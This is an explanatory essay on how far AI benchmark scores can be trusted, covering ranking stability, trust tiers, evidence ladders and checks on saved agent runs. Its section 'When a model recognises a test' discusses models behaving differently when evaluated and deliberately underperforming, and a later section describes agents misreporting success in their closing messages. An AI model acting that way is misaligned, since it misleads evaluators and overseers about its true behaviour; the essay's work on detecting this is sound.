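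These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to do better at everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this general factor. A fairer test of the labels would compare models of similar overall ability and check whether some are relatively good at reasoning and others at recall.

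Safety tests can show low agreement even when each one is sound, because they may cover different topics. One refusal benchmark may cover weapons and another harassment, and a developer may have trained a model to be strict about only one of them. A company that reported "refusal: 95%" from either test would mislead anyone who assumed that the label covered both.

Desai and colleagues say their method separates refusal from over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). Models that score well on one test tend to score badly on the other. But a single tendency to refuse everything would produce the same pattern, since it would raise scores on the first test and lower them on the second. Elsewhere in the paper, they judge separation by the strength of a correlation regardless of its sign, and by that rule a strong negative correlation is a failure to separate.

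The method of scoring also mattered. In a subset of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the team estimated how far a shared label and a shared format each predicted agreement between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.138 for the label and 0.275 for the format. When format meant only whether both benchmarks used a language model as the grader, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the label no longer helped predict agreement. Likewise, in bias tests, rankings from one benchmark's gender and race questions agreed more closely than rankings from two benchmarks' gender questions.

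### A bias test that rewards careful reading

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is often the only bias test that companies report with a new commercial model. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, describes one of Truong's examples, in which John and Mary are going to the gym and the model has to say who is stronger. It can answer John, Mary or "we don't know". The text doesn't mention their strength, so "we don't know" is correct. A model that picks John, following the stereotype, counts as biased.

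Koyejo's objection is that a biased model can pass by noticing the trick, while an unbiased model can fail by misreading the question. With two kinds of model and two ways of reading, there are four cases:

| | Notices that the text doesn't say | Doesn't notice |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model | "We don't know": correct | John: wrong |
| Unbiased model | "We don't know": correct | John or Mary: wrong |

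Accuracy is the same in both rows. It depends only on whether the model notices the missing information, which is a matter of reading and reasoning. Bias affects only which wrong answer the model gives. When wrong, a biased model would choose John far more often than Mary, while an unbiased one would choose them about equally. BBQ has a separate bias score, but companies more often report accuracy.

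Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly, on average, with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, which supports Koyejo's objection. The difference in average correlation strength was 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23. The team had reason to expect this result because an earlier analysis by other researchers had suggested it.

They did a similar test on DecodingTrust-Fair, which asks a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as race, gender, age and education, and penalises differences between groups. A model that knows about real inequality may show larger differences and score worse. The benchmark correlated more strongly with knowledge tests than with bias tests, by 0.14 (interval 0.05 to 0.24). However, the team chose the hypothesis after seeing the strong correlations in the same data, which makes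 the result look more certain than it is, just as reporting only the best of ten runs would.

A second Stanford study, which TecnoAndroid also describes, concerns safety tests translated from English. An attack that fails in English may succeed in another language because the model was trained on less text in that language. A clumsy translation can also make a question vaguer or harder. A single score combines both effects, so the researchers propose separate estimates of the request's difficulty, the model's general robustness and the gap between languages.

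### When a model recognises a test

A model that spots the trick in the John and Mary question has recognised a test, in a small way. This is a more serious problem when evaluators want to know how a model will behave in ordinary use. Safety tests often look different from ordinary use. The scenario may be unusually tidy, the company in it may have an obviously invented name, or a chance to misbehave may turn up too conveniently. If the model responds to those signs, the test measures how it behaves when tested rather than how it behaves in ordinary use.

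Suppose a model refuses 98% of the harmful requests it classifies as tests and 80% of the others. If it classifies 90% of the benchmark's items as tests, its score is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 80, or about 96%. If it classifies only 5% of harmful requests in ordinary use as tests, its refusal rate there is 0.05 × 98 + 0.95 × 80, or about 81%.

This can happen without the model intending to deceive. Its developer may have trained it to refuse requests that resemble the ones in safety tests, and the training may not have fully carried over to requests that look different. The score can also be too low, because a model that treats a scenario as fiction may do something in it that it would refuse to do for a real user.

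Tests of ability are less affected when a model recognises them, because recognising a test doesn't let a model do something it can't do. The model could still deliberately underperform, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability.

Evaluators can put the same request in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one, and compare the results. A difference is good evidence that the setting matters, but finding none is less reassuring, because the model may be responding to some sign of a test that both versions share. Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested may itself give it the idea. The most direct check is to compare test results with behaviour in real use after release, but that comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

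### Rankings that survive when scores don't

A test's scores can be too high or too low and still put the models in roughly the right order, as FrontierMath's did before Epoch AI corrected the benchmark.

The classic evidence comes from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model has to name the object in a photograph. They took 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid labellers the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%. With 10,000 images, chance could explain only about 1 point. The order of the models barely changed:

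| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

If years of tuning on the old images had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most. They tended to lose slightly less. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their new candidate images, so they concluded that the new test was a little harder. On ImageNet, the relationship between the scores was close to

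new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Two classifiers with original scores of 80% and 76% would be expected to score about 68.6% and 64.2% on the new images. The leader's margin would grow slightly, from 4 points to about 4.4, even though both scores would drop by more than 11 points.

The order was less stable among models with nearly equal scores. NASNet-A scored 0.4 points below PNASNet on the old images but ranked two places above it on the new ones. A ranking of more than 60 models can look almost unchanged even when the top few swap places. The new images came from the same process as the old ones, so the experiment can't show whether ImageNet measures "vision" in any wider sense.

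Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, acknowledges the usual complaints about gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In the institute's essay of the same title about the book, he accepts these complaints and asks why benchmarks drove progress anyway. He answers that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, while accuracies don't. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

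### Unequal preparation for the test

Every design in the ImageNot experiment was trained from scratch, so all of them had the same preparation for the new task. This matters because language models have had whatever preparation their developers gave them. Hardt compares them to students, among whom a weaker one who crammed for the exam may beat a better one who didn't. He therefore doesn't claim that the old stability extends to today's language models. He also thinks that combining many tasks into one ranking makes the ranking sensitive to irrelevant changes. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, an October 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, describes him as believing that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but can be fixed.

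Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argued that one model family's apparent superiority over another may come from more training on the kind of task in the test. To correct for this, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, proposed giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. They studied 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Without this training, the models ranked in contradictory orders, even on benchmarks of similar skills. With it, rankings within a model family went from strong disagreement across benchmarks to near-perfect agreement.

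Wang and Heckel (2026), working at another institution, found the same thing with a different method in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They trained each model on one solved example so that it learned the answer format. Then they had it answer each benchmark question repeatedly and rewarded the answer it gave most often, which required no answer key. The model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, differed before this training and were largely the same after it.

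Wang and Heckel also compared fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with the original. The fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average, though some of that gap may reflect different test settings, since the scores came from separate papers. Once all the models had the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared, except for one group that had learned from a stronger model's answers and kept its lead. The preparation included training on the test's own questions, which may seem like contamination, but when Wang and Heckel trained on only half the questions, the models did about equally well on both halves.

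Giving models equal preparation before a test measures their potential, which matters to someone who plans to train a model further. Someone who will use a model as it comes has no reason to discount the preparation it already had, because that is part of what they get. Evaluators also can't apply this method to a model unless its developer lets them train it.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt report that after models receive equal preparation, essentially one factor explains the whole table of scores, so a single number for each model largely predicts its results on every benchmark. This agreement makes the rankings easier to trust, but it also means that a "reasoning" ranking adds little to a "knowledge" ranking. Desai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about capability benchmarks without giving the models any extra training.

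Rankings can also change when the test questions are reworded. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) reworded the test data for models that turn text into numbers, for uses such as search. It compared the old and new rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. The average was 0.761 on multilingual data and 0.555 on English, so about 12% and 22% of pairs swapped. Rankings from repeated rewordings agreed with each other better than with the original ranking, so chance in the rewording was not the main cause.

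### When the order is enough

If a company will use either A or B for the same job at the same price, it only needs to know which is better, and the benchmark ranking is enough if it carries over to the job. If B costs half as much, the company also needs to know how large the difference is. If it might use neither model, or wants to stop having people check the answers, it needs to know how well each model will do on the job. A classifier that scored 80% on the original ImageNet would meet a 75% requirement, but it would be expected to score 68.6% on the rebuilt test and fail, even if it still ranked first.

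Regulatory thresholds and comparisons with people also depend on the level of a score, not just on how models rank. A safety test may correctly rank a model as the most likely to refuse harmful requests even though that model still complies too often to be released.

People often use METR's time horizon to forecast when AI will be able to replace workers. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that it reveals almost nothing about when this will happen, partly because the tasks are so unlike real jobs. METR lists several of the differences: software can score every task automatically, no task involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes.

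Witkin's conclusion is too strong if the unrealistic tasks inflate every model's horizon by about the same factor. Suppose the true horizons on real work are a tenth of the measured ones. The ranking and the doubling time would still be right, and models would reach any given level about 3.3 doubling times later than the graph suggests. But the factor may not be constant. Developers can train models most easily on tasks that software can score, so models may be improving faster on METR's tasks than on real work. In that case the measured growth rate would also be too high, and forecasts based on it would be less accurate for more distant dates.

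## Trust ladders and other grades of evidence

METR can calculate an interval for a model's time horizon, but it can't calculate one from its data for how much its tasks differ from real jobs. Likewise, the interval around A's 84% covers luck but not leaked questions, a lenient grader or a misleading benchmark name. A trust level is a judgement about these other sources of error, stated separately from the score. Giving A's score a low trust level means that 84% is weak evidence for a particular use, not that A is bad at the task.

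In *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2022) list four steps at which an analysis can go wrong: choosing data to stand in for a real-world question, turning the question into mathematics, choosing an algorithm to solve it, and writing the code. An ordinary uncertainty interval is calculated as if most of these steps had gone right. One of the team helped to build the Economist's forecast of the 2020 US presidential election, which already allowed for polling errors beyond sampling noise. After the forecast went live, the forecasters noticed some implausible intervals. They had made flawed assumptions about how results in different states move together, and had to revise the model and explain the changes publicly.

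Some systematic errors don't need a trust level because evaluators can measure them. If people mark a sample of A's answers, the evaluator can correct A's score for a lenient grader and widen the interval to account for uncertainty in the correction. This is more informative than a trust level, which is most useful for errors that evaluators can't measure.

### Rating numbers and medical evidence

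Funtowicz and Ravetz (1990), in *The NUSAP Categories*, set out a notation for numbers used in policy. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are familiar from any measurement with an error bar. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, assessment is an expert judgement of how reliable the number is, and pedigree is a systematic evaluation of how people produced it. Experts typically rate each pedigree criterion from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong). An invented entry for A might look like this:

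| Part | Entry for A's score |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 84 |
| Unit | % of 250 items marked correct |
| Spread | ± 4.5 points |
| Assessment | Fairly reliable, but more likely too high than too low |
| Pedigree | Answer key 3, choice of questions 3, record of settings 4, search for leaks 0 |

The separate pedigree ratings are the most useful part because a reader can see from the zero that nobody looked for leaks. Their average alone, 2.5, would sound acceptable.

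Medicine has a more widely used system called GRADE, which Guyatt and colleagues described in 2008. It rates the evidence about each outcome of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers don't assign the treatment, starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating by one or two levels for any of five reasons, which all have rough counterparts in AI evaluation:

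| Reason to lower the rating | Counterpart in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias in how researchers ran the studies | A lenient grader or leaked questions |
| Inconsistent results between studies | A ranking that changes from one benchmark to another |
| Indirectness: the patients or outcomes differ from those of interest | Exam questions standing in for work on a ward |
| Imprecision | A wide confidence interval |
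| Publication bias | A developer publishing only the best of ten runs |

Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely remaining biases would all make it look smaller. In that last case, the true effect is probably at least as large as the observed one.

GRADE treats a wide interval as only one of five possible weaknesses, so a precise result can still get a low rating. Its rule of raising the rating when an effect is large transfers less well to AI evaluations. A very large medical effect is hard to explain by bias alone, but ordinary harness choices can change an AI score greatly. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 80 points between two harnesses at the same level of effort.

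### Four tiers with ceilings

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, propose a trust system for AI evaluation. They object to trust inflation, their term for when overall confidence in an evaluation exceeds the reliability of its weakest part. They give three causes: averages hide weak results, models grade other models from their own family, and old results stay on leaderboards after they stop being informative.

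Under their proposal, every score would carry an evidence tier, a declared scope and an expiry date. Each tier has a ceiling on reliability that no amount of extra data can raise:

| Tier | Type of evidence | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Language model as judge, crowd annotation | 0.70 |
| F1 | Structured rubric, automatic metric | 0.85 |
| F2 | Controlled human evaluation, A/B test | 0.95 |
| F3 | Mathematical proof, formally proved property | 1.00 |

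The scope states the task, language, range of model sizes and date that the result covers. If someone uses the score for a different population, it should count for less in proportion to how poorly that population matches the scope, though the paper gives no formula for the reduction.

Gilda and Gilda say that the ceilings "are not arbitrary", but the numbers don't follow from the evidence they cite. For the F0 ceiling, they cite a 2025 Anthropic report that found Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25% faithful and DeepSeek R1 39% faithful. Anthropic put hints in questions and counted how often a model that used a hint mentioned it in its written reasoning. That measures whether models disclose what shaped their answers, but a grader's marks could be right or wrong whether or not it discloses its reasons. Even if the figures did measure grading, there is no obvious way to get from 25–39% to 0.70, and they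 don't measure crowd annotators, who have the same ceiling.

They also cite evidence that model graders reward style over substance. This evidence is relevant but doesn't imply any particular ceiling, and graders vary too much for a single ceiling to apply to all of them. For example, the graders that Lee and colleagues tested were more useful on AlpacaEval than on Chatbot Arena data.

The paper offers no evidence for 0.85. The research Gilda and Gilda cite for 0.95 points to a lower number. In that research, most human evaluations of generated text failed to reproduce, and the rankings from the original and repeat evaluations often correlated below 0.8. A ceiling of 1.00 for a proof is reasonable for the exact statement proved, but someone may have proved the wrong property.

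Which tier provides better evidence also depends on the task. For a multiplication problem, an automatic comparison with a correct key is better evidence than a controlled study of what people think of the answer. The lowest tier includes all language model judges, so a judge from the tested model's own family gets the same 0.70 as an unrelated one, although self-grading is one of the main practices the paper criticizes.

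Gilda and Gilda answer the objection that tiers could harden into bureaucracy by describing the tiers as defaults that the research community should calibrate. This is sensible, but it means the present numbers are provisional.

### Is 0.85 a score or a degree of trust?

Accuracy and trust are easy to confuse because both can be numbers between 0 and 1. Gilda and Gilda compare them directly, reporting that top scores of 0.97 on OpenBookQA (elementary science) and 0.86 on MedQA (medical exams) exceed the 0.85 trust ceiling for automatic metrics. They say that the tiers cap the claims on such tests.

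Reducing 0.97 to 0.85 would misstate the result, because the model got 97% of the questions right. It would also erase an 11-point difference between models scoring 97% and 86%. A's 84% would stay the same, as would a score of 30% from a very unreliable grader, because a ceiling affects only high scores. For measures where lower is better, the cap would improve the reported result. If a language model judge found that 90% of attacks on a model succeeded, reducing the figure to 70% would make the model look safer.

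The proposal makes more sense if the ceiling applies to a second number printed beside the score. A's entry would then be an accuracy of 84% with a reliability of at most 0.85. But the paper doesn't specify what a reliability of 0.85 predicts. It could mean that 85% of claims with that rating should survive a later test using better evidence. Researchers could check this the way they check a model's stated confidence. Until they do, words such as "moderate" would convey about as much as the decimals and look less exact.

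### Averages, minimums and weakest links

Gilda and Gilda illustrate trust inflation with a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factuality, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The mean of 0.79 suggests a capable system, but their weakest-link rule reports the minimum, 0.41. They argue that because a fluent falsehood is still false, fluency can't make up for weak factuality.

The example is a good argument against averaging unlike qualities, but 0.41 is the model's weakest performance, not the weakest evidence about it. Suppose experts measured factuality in a controlled study, and a language model judged fluency and coherence. The factuality score would then have the best evidence of the four, with a ceiling of 0.95, and the high fluency and coherence scores would have the worst, with a ceiling of 0.70. A reader needs to know both how well the model performed and how strong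 the evidence is, and a single minimum can show only one of these.

The first objection that Gilda and Gilda anticipate is that the minimum is too harsh on a model that excels in nine areas out of ten. They reply that it is only one end of a range, and that evaluators should state where on the range they stand. To do this, an evaluator sorts the n scores from highest to lowest and gives the i-th score a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The pessimism of the result is

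ρ = 1 − [(n − 1)w₁ + (n − 2)w₂ + … + 0 × wₙ] / (n − 1)

The combined score is the minimum when all the weight is on the lowest score (ρ = 1), the mean when the weights are equal (ρ = 0.5), and the maximum when all the weight is on the highest score (ρ = 0). Gilda and Gilda recommend the minimum for safety-critical uses, because overestimating reliability does more harm there than underestimating it.

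Stating ρ isn't enough, though, because different weights can have the same ρ. These three sets all have a pessimism of 0.5:

| Weights, from highest score to lowest | Result for the example |
|---|---|
| 0, ½, ½, 0 | 0.90 |
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.79 |
| ½, 0, 0, ½ | 0.68 |

An evaluator therefore has to publish the weights, or better still the four scores.

The minimum isn't always cautious either. Suppose the four figures were pass rates for four tests on the same set of answers. If the tests were independent, the share passing all of them would be 0.92 × 0.41 × 0.95 × 0.88, or about 0.32. Depending on how the failures overlapped, it could be as low as 0.16 or as high as 0.41, the minimum of the four figures.

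When all the evidence concerns a single quality, the weakest-link rule can reward evaluators for discarding some of it. If experts and a language model both judge factuality and agree, combining their judgments under the rule lowers the ceiling from 0.95 to 0.70, and deleting the model's judgments raises it back to 0.95. Gilda and Gilda allow a different rule for evidence that isn't a chain of requirements, so an evaluator must first decide whether the evidence forms such a chain.

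### The HELM comparison

Gilda and Gilda ranked models by mean and by minimum score on two public leaderboards from Stanford's HELM project to show that the choice matters. On HELM Capabilities, with 22 models and five benchmarks, four models were in the top five of both rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 5th by mean to 12th by minimum because it scored only 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. On HELM Lite, with 54 models and ten tests, one model moved 21 places, and no model was in the top five of both rankings.

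Much of the complete change at the top may come from mixing scales. One of the ten HELM Lite tests reports BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short runs of words it shares with a reference translation. Good translations with different wording lose marks, so a BLEU of 0.26 isn't comparable with getting 26% of exam questions right. Gilda and Gilda name this 0.26 as the weakest link on HELM Lite, so a ranking by minimum is probably close to a ranking by BLEU near the top of the table. A model with 0.95 on nine exams and 0.24 on translation would rank below one with 0.60 on the exams and 0.25 on translation. The mean also mixes the scales, but translation makes up only a tenth of it.

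Luck also affects the minimum more. If a model's true score were the same on ten tests and each measured score had a standard error of 2 points, we would expect its lowest measured score to be about 3 points below the true score, just as we would expect the best of the ten to be about 3 points above it.

A buyer can avoid both problems by setting a separate requirement for each quality, such as at least 90% for factuality, and checking whether each interval clears its requirement. The HELM comparison shows that the method of combining scores can change the winner, but it doesn't test the tiers, because the ceilings didn't alter the ranking by minimum. Gilda and Gilda leave expiry dates to future work.

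### When a score expires

Gilda and Gilda suggest that crowd annotations might stay valid for weeks, controlled human studies for months and formal proofs indefinitely. Once a result expired, its reliability would drop to a minimum level meaning "uncertain, not disproved". They cite an estimate that a fixed public test set lasts six to twelve months before contamination makes its scores meaningless.

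That estimate is a reason to stop using an old benchmark on new models, but not to distrust old scores. If the questions leaked in June, a model whose training ended in March was not trained on the leaked questions. Its score can still become irrelevant, for example if the company changes the model but keeps the name. When a score expires therefore depends more on events than on its age. Scores on the original FrontierMath went out of date when Epoch AI released a corrected version, and nobody could have predicted that date when the scores came out.

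Dates could also encourage developers to rerun a benchmark just to make the result look recent. Gilda and Gilda reply that refreshing weak evidence restores it only to its low ceiling. But a developer who reruns a leaked benchmark on a new model still gets a recent date and probably a higher score within the same tier. A fixed date is still useful as a reminder to check whether anything has changed.

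### Ladders of checks passed

Other systems grade a result by the tests it has survived. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, describe Brain Researcher, software that helps AI agents analyse brain scans. It limits what an agent may claim according to a ladder:

| Level | What has happened | Strongest claim allowed |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The data and tools are available | The analysis can run |
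| L1 | An effect appears in a first test | Exploratory signal |
| L2 | The effect survives changes of method | Result that holds under stated conditions |
| L3 | Checks rule out leakage and similar faults | Validated internal result |
| L4 | The effect holds on held-out or outside data | Stronger claim to generalise |
| L5 | A review has fitted the wording to the evidence | Accepted or qualified claim |

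A result without external data can't be rated above L3, however many internal checks it passes. This ladder is more informative than a tier based on the type of evidence, because each level corresponds to something the researcher did. A reader who sees L2 knows that the leakage checks are missing or failed.

The order of the levels is harder to defend. In a sample record from an earlier project, the software's predictions of people's behaviour correlated with the real values at 0.190. The result passed permutation tests (L3), which check whether shuffled data could produce such a correlation, but failed a check for confounds (L2). After adjustment for demographics and IQ, the correlation fell to 0.105, which is 55% of the original, and the rule required 70%. The record marks the claim "accepted" and adds that it isn't robust to those factors. No single level describes that result, and the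 note about its scope is more informative than the word "accepted". L5 also differs in kind from the other levels because it concerns careful wording, which adds no evidence.

Passing a set of checks doesn't protect a result from errors that nobody thought to check for. In one study, an agent counted any statistically significant difference as support for a hypothesis, even in the wrong direction. The automated review missed this, and support looked nearly universal until a person read the code. After the correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis. The team added a check for direction and later tested the review on 60 cases. The review accepted none of the 16 invalid ones, but with so few cases, the true rate of accepting invalid claims could still be as high as 19%. The team had also assembled the cases after fixing the fault.

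*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) proposes a similar ladder for simulators that roboticists use to test control software. Its top level requires a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes. According to the paper, nobody has yet established whether the levels are sufficient or in the right order. The same caution applies to most of these ladders, because they are based on reasoning about what should matter rather than on records of which results held up.

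### Limiting the wording instead of the number

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, leaves the number alone and grades the sentence that someone writes about it. Evidence "licenses" some claims and withholds stronger ones:

| Level | What the writer may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | AI proposed a possibility | It is plausible and fits the literature |
| L1 | A model or simulation supports it | Computational tests with baselines and leakage checks |
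| L2 | This experiment supports it | A controlled experiment with statistics |
| L3 | Independent work supports it | Another dataset, group of subjects or laboratory |
| L4 | The mechanism is causal | Interventions and negative controls |
| L5 | The pattern holds generally, within stated limits | Replication in several settings |
| L6 | It is ready for practical use | Evidence of safety and effectiveness in use |

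Li calls the shortfall between the evidence a claim needs and the evidence it has "epistemic debt". Researchers can remove it by collecting more evidence or by making a weaker claim. One example is A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that became known for discovering 43 new materials. After a correction and later discussion, Li says that A-Lab demonstrated an automated way to propose, make and analyse target compounds, but that the claim of novelty needs independent review.

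For A and B, this approach has a clear advantage over a ceiling because it keeps the 84% as it is and changes "A is the better doctor" to "A answered more of these 250 medical questions correctly". Li also requires writers to state the stronger claim that the evidence does not support, and applies the rule to what a title or chart implies as well as to its literal words. The news reports that set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would break this rule, although both figures were accurate.

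*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) builds a similar rule into a system that checks software. The system gives the verdict "verified" only when its method can settle the exact question either way, and "supported" if any part of the case rests on weaker evidence, such as a careful reading of the code. It records the source of the evidence separately, because the source doesn't show how much the evidence can prove.

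Restricting the wording works only if readers notice the difference between "supported" and "verified", and many will look only at the number. Somebody must also decide which level a claim needs. Li acknowledges that this varies by field, since a checked mathematical proof needs no replication, and offers the ladder as a template. Li's more formal account describes support along seven dimensions instead of a single scale, including directness, independence, reproducibility and validity in other settings. It allows that two bodies of evidence may differ without either being stronger overall.

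### Why one ladder may not be enough

Verma rejects the single ladder, arguing that it merges independent properties. A record should separately state where a result came from, how thoroughly anyone has repeated it, which models and tasks it covers, and whether it is still current. It should also name the kind of claim, such as accuracy or speed, and the data file behind it.

Verma's own corrections illustrate the problem. Storing and reusing calculations for text that several prompts share changed the wording of 40% of replies when first measured and 51.5% when measured again, so repetition improved the estimate. Another result suggested that a model with a newer design was faster than one with an older design, but the two had run on different inference engines. On the same engine, the older design had 2.7 to 5.2 times the throughput of the newer one in the tests Verma reports. Repeating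 the original comparison a hundred times would have moved it up a ladder of replication without correcting the conclusion. A result's scope is also separate from its repeatability. The scoring method on MMLU affected some models far more than others, so even a perfectly repeatable result on Qwen would be weak evidence about Mistral.

"Independent" is slightly too strong, because a result that several laboratories have repeated will often cover more conditions too. Verma needs to show only that none of these properties determines the others, and the examples do show that. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) makes the same point about its own ladder, which rises from demonstrations to controlled benchmarks and then to tests on real code repositories. A large benchmark may compare two systems more precisely than a small field trial,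 but the trial is better evidence of how they perform in real use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise advises against adding different kinds of evidence into one score.

Huang and colleagues use three separate certificates instead of a ladder for their graders of emotional-support conversations. Grader families have to agree on the ranking of models, the findings have to recur with other graders, and the graders have to rank models released 17 months apart in their known order of capability. The last test is weaker than it looks because newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so a grader that rewarded only polished writing might pass it. Because the certificates are separate, a reader can discount that one and keep the other two.

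Someone making a decision still needs a verdict, which a list of six properties doesn't provide. GRADE offers a workable compromise, because reviewers record each weakness separately before they choose an overall rating. A trust level is always for a particular use, so a regulator and a hobbyist could reasonably reach different trust levels from the same record of A's evaluation.

### Five replications on a leaked benchmark

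Suppose five labs each run A on the same 250 questions and get an average of 84%. They then discover the leak from the contamination example. A gets all 50 leaked questions right but scores 80% on the other 200. B never saw any of the questions and scores 80% on both parts.

The systems treat this result very differently:

- **Gilda and Gilda's tiers.** An answer key counts as an automatic metric, so the ceiling is 0.85 and the 84% passes. Each new run also renews the expiry date. The leak matters only if the evaluator thinks to add it as a weak link.
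- **The PROOF Ladder.** *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) proposes this ladder for AI-assisted science. Its highest level requires trusted outsiders to regenerate the result and confirm this publicly. If the same rule applied to benchmarks, five laboratories could take A's score to the top. The paper itself warns that this level doesn't mean a result is correct.
- **Brain Researcher's ladder.** The result can't pass the leakage check at L3, so it stays at L2 at best.
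- **Li's ladder.** Five laboratories could satisfy a loose reading of L3, because "independent laboratory" is one of the options. But L1 requires leakage checks. If a claim has to meet every lower level first, the result drops to L0, which is too low for a score that five teams have confirmed.
- **Verma's record.** The result is well replicated, its scope is one set of questions, and its status should carry a warning about the leak. Both facts remain visible.

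Verma's record fits best because the replications are good evidence for one claim and almost useless for others:

| Claim | What the five runs contribute |
|---|---|
| The harness marks about 84% of A's answers correct on these 250 questions | Strong support, to within about a point |
| A would score about 84% on 250 new questions | Little support, since 80% is a better guess |
| A beats B on questions of this kind | No support, since they tie on the 200 clean questions |
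| A is better than B at the work the benchmark is named for | No support |

A sixth laboratory would add almost nothing. One run of both models on 250 new questions would measure the right thing, though less precisely, with a margin of about 5 points on A's score instead of 1.

The case is harder when the laboratories only suspect a leak. If they think that between 0% and 20% of the questions leaked, and that A would get every leaked question right, its accuracy on the rest lies between 80% and 84%. They can publish that range, which is more useful than the words "low trust". But the range holds only if training on the leaked questions didn't help A answer the others. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, such training did help with other questions. The laboratories can't calculate the size of any such help from A's answers, so they would have to state it as a judgement.

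## Checking whether a recorded score holds up

Most of the ladders in the previous section grade a type of evidence, so an answer key gets the same tier for all 210 of A's correct answers, even if A worked out 160 of them and remembered the other 50 from a leak. If the evaluator kept the run's records, people can check each result, for example by rerunning the grader on a saved answer or searching the log for where the answer first appeared.

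### Four checks on a saved run

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) applies four checks to the recorded results of AI agents. Its software needs the agent's transcript, the files the agent produced and a grader that works offline.

The software first runs the benchmark's own grader on the saved output and compares the new result with the recorded one. A language model has already sorted the grader's conditions by severity, so a wrong value is treated as more serious than a packaging error. Suppose an agent computes the right values but saves them in result.csv, when the grader requires results.csv. If the task never specified the file name, the software can note that the recorded zero understates the quality of the work. In the study, every case considered for such a note also had wrong values.

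Next, the software traces where each answer value came from. It uses the reference answer, which the agent never saw, to pick out the values that matter. It then looks for each one in the output of the agent's commands, in the prompt and files the agent read, and in text the agent typed. A value that a script computed counts as real work. A correct value that appears in no command output and in nothing the agent read has no visible origin. GPT-5.5 judges unclear cases three times, and a run fails only if a majority of the judgments go against it. The judge clears a value if the task allowed a direct answer.

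The software also compares the agent's closing message with the outcome. If an agent claims success but its recorded score is zero, the agent may have misreported its work or the grader may have been faulty, so the software uses the re-graded outcome. A false claim counts against the run only if the work has a concrete defect, such as a missing file.

Finally, the agent repeats the task five times under the same settings, and the software checks whether all the scores fall in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

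Two recorded passes, both with full marks, had different results when checked. GPT-5.6 Sol passed a task about annotating genetic variants. Re-grading reproduced the pass, and the agent's claim of success matched it. But the pass failed two other checks. The task required the agent to compute the credited value, which was already in the prompt, and the five repeats scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed a task about pricing financial options. The software traced all 60 credited values to command output or input files, and all five repeats scored 1, so this pass cleared every check.

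### Why the score stays as it was

Sediqin and colleagues report the findings beside the recorded score and never change the score itself. Suppose 30 of A's 210 passes fail a check. Lowering the score from 84% to 72% would imply that A got those 30 questions wrong, but some of its answers may be right and have an incomplete log, or be right answers that A gives only some of the time. The new score also wouldn't be comparable with B's 80% unless B had gone through the same checks.

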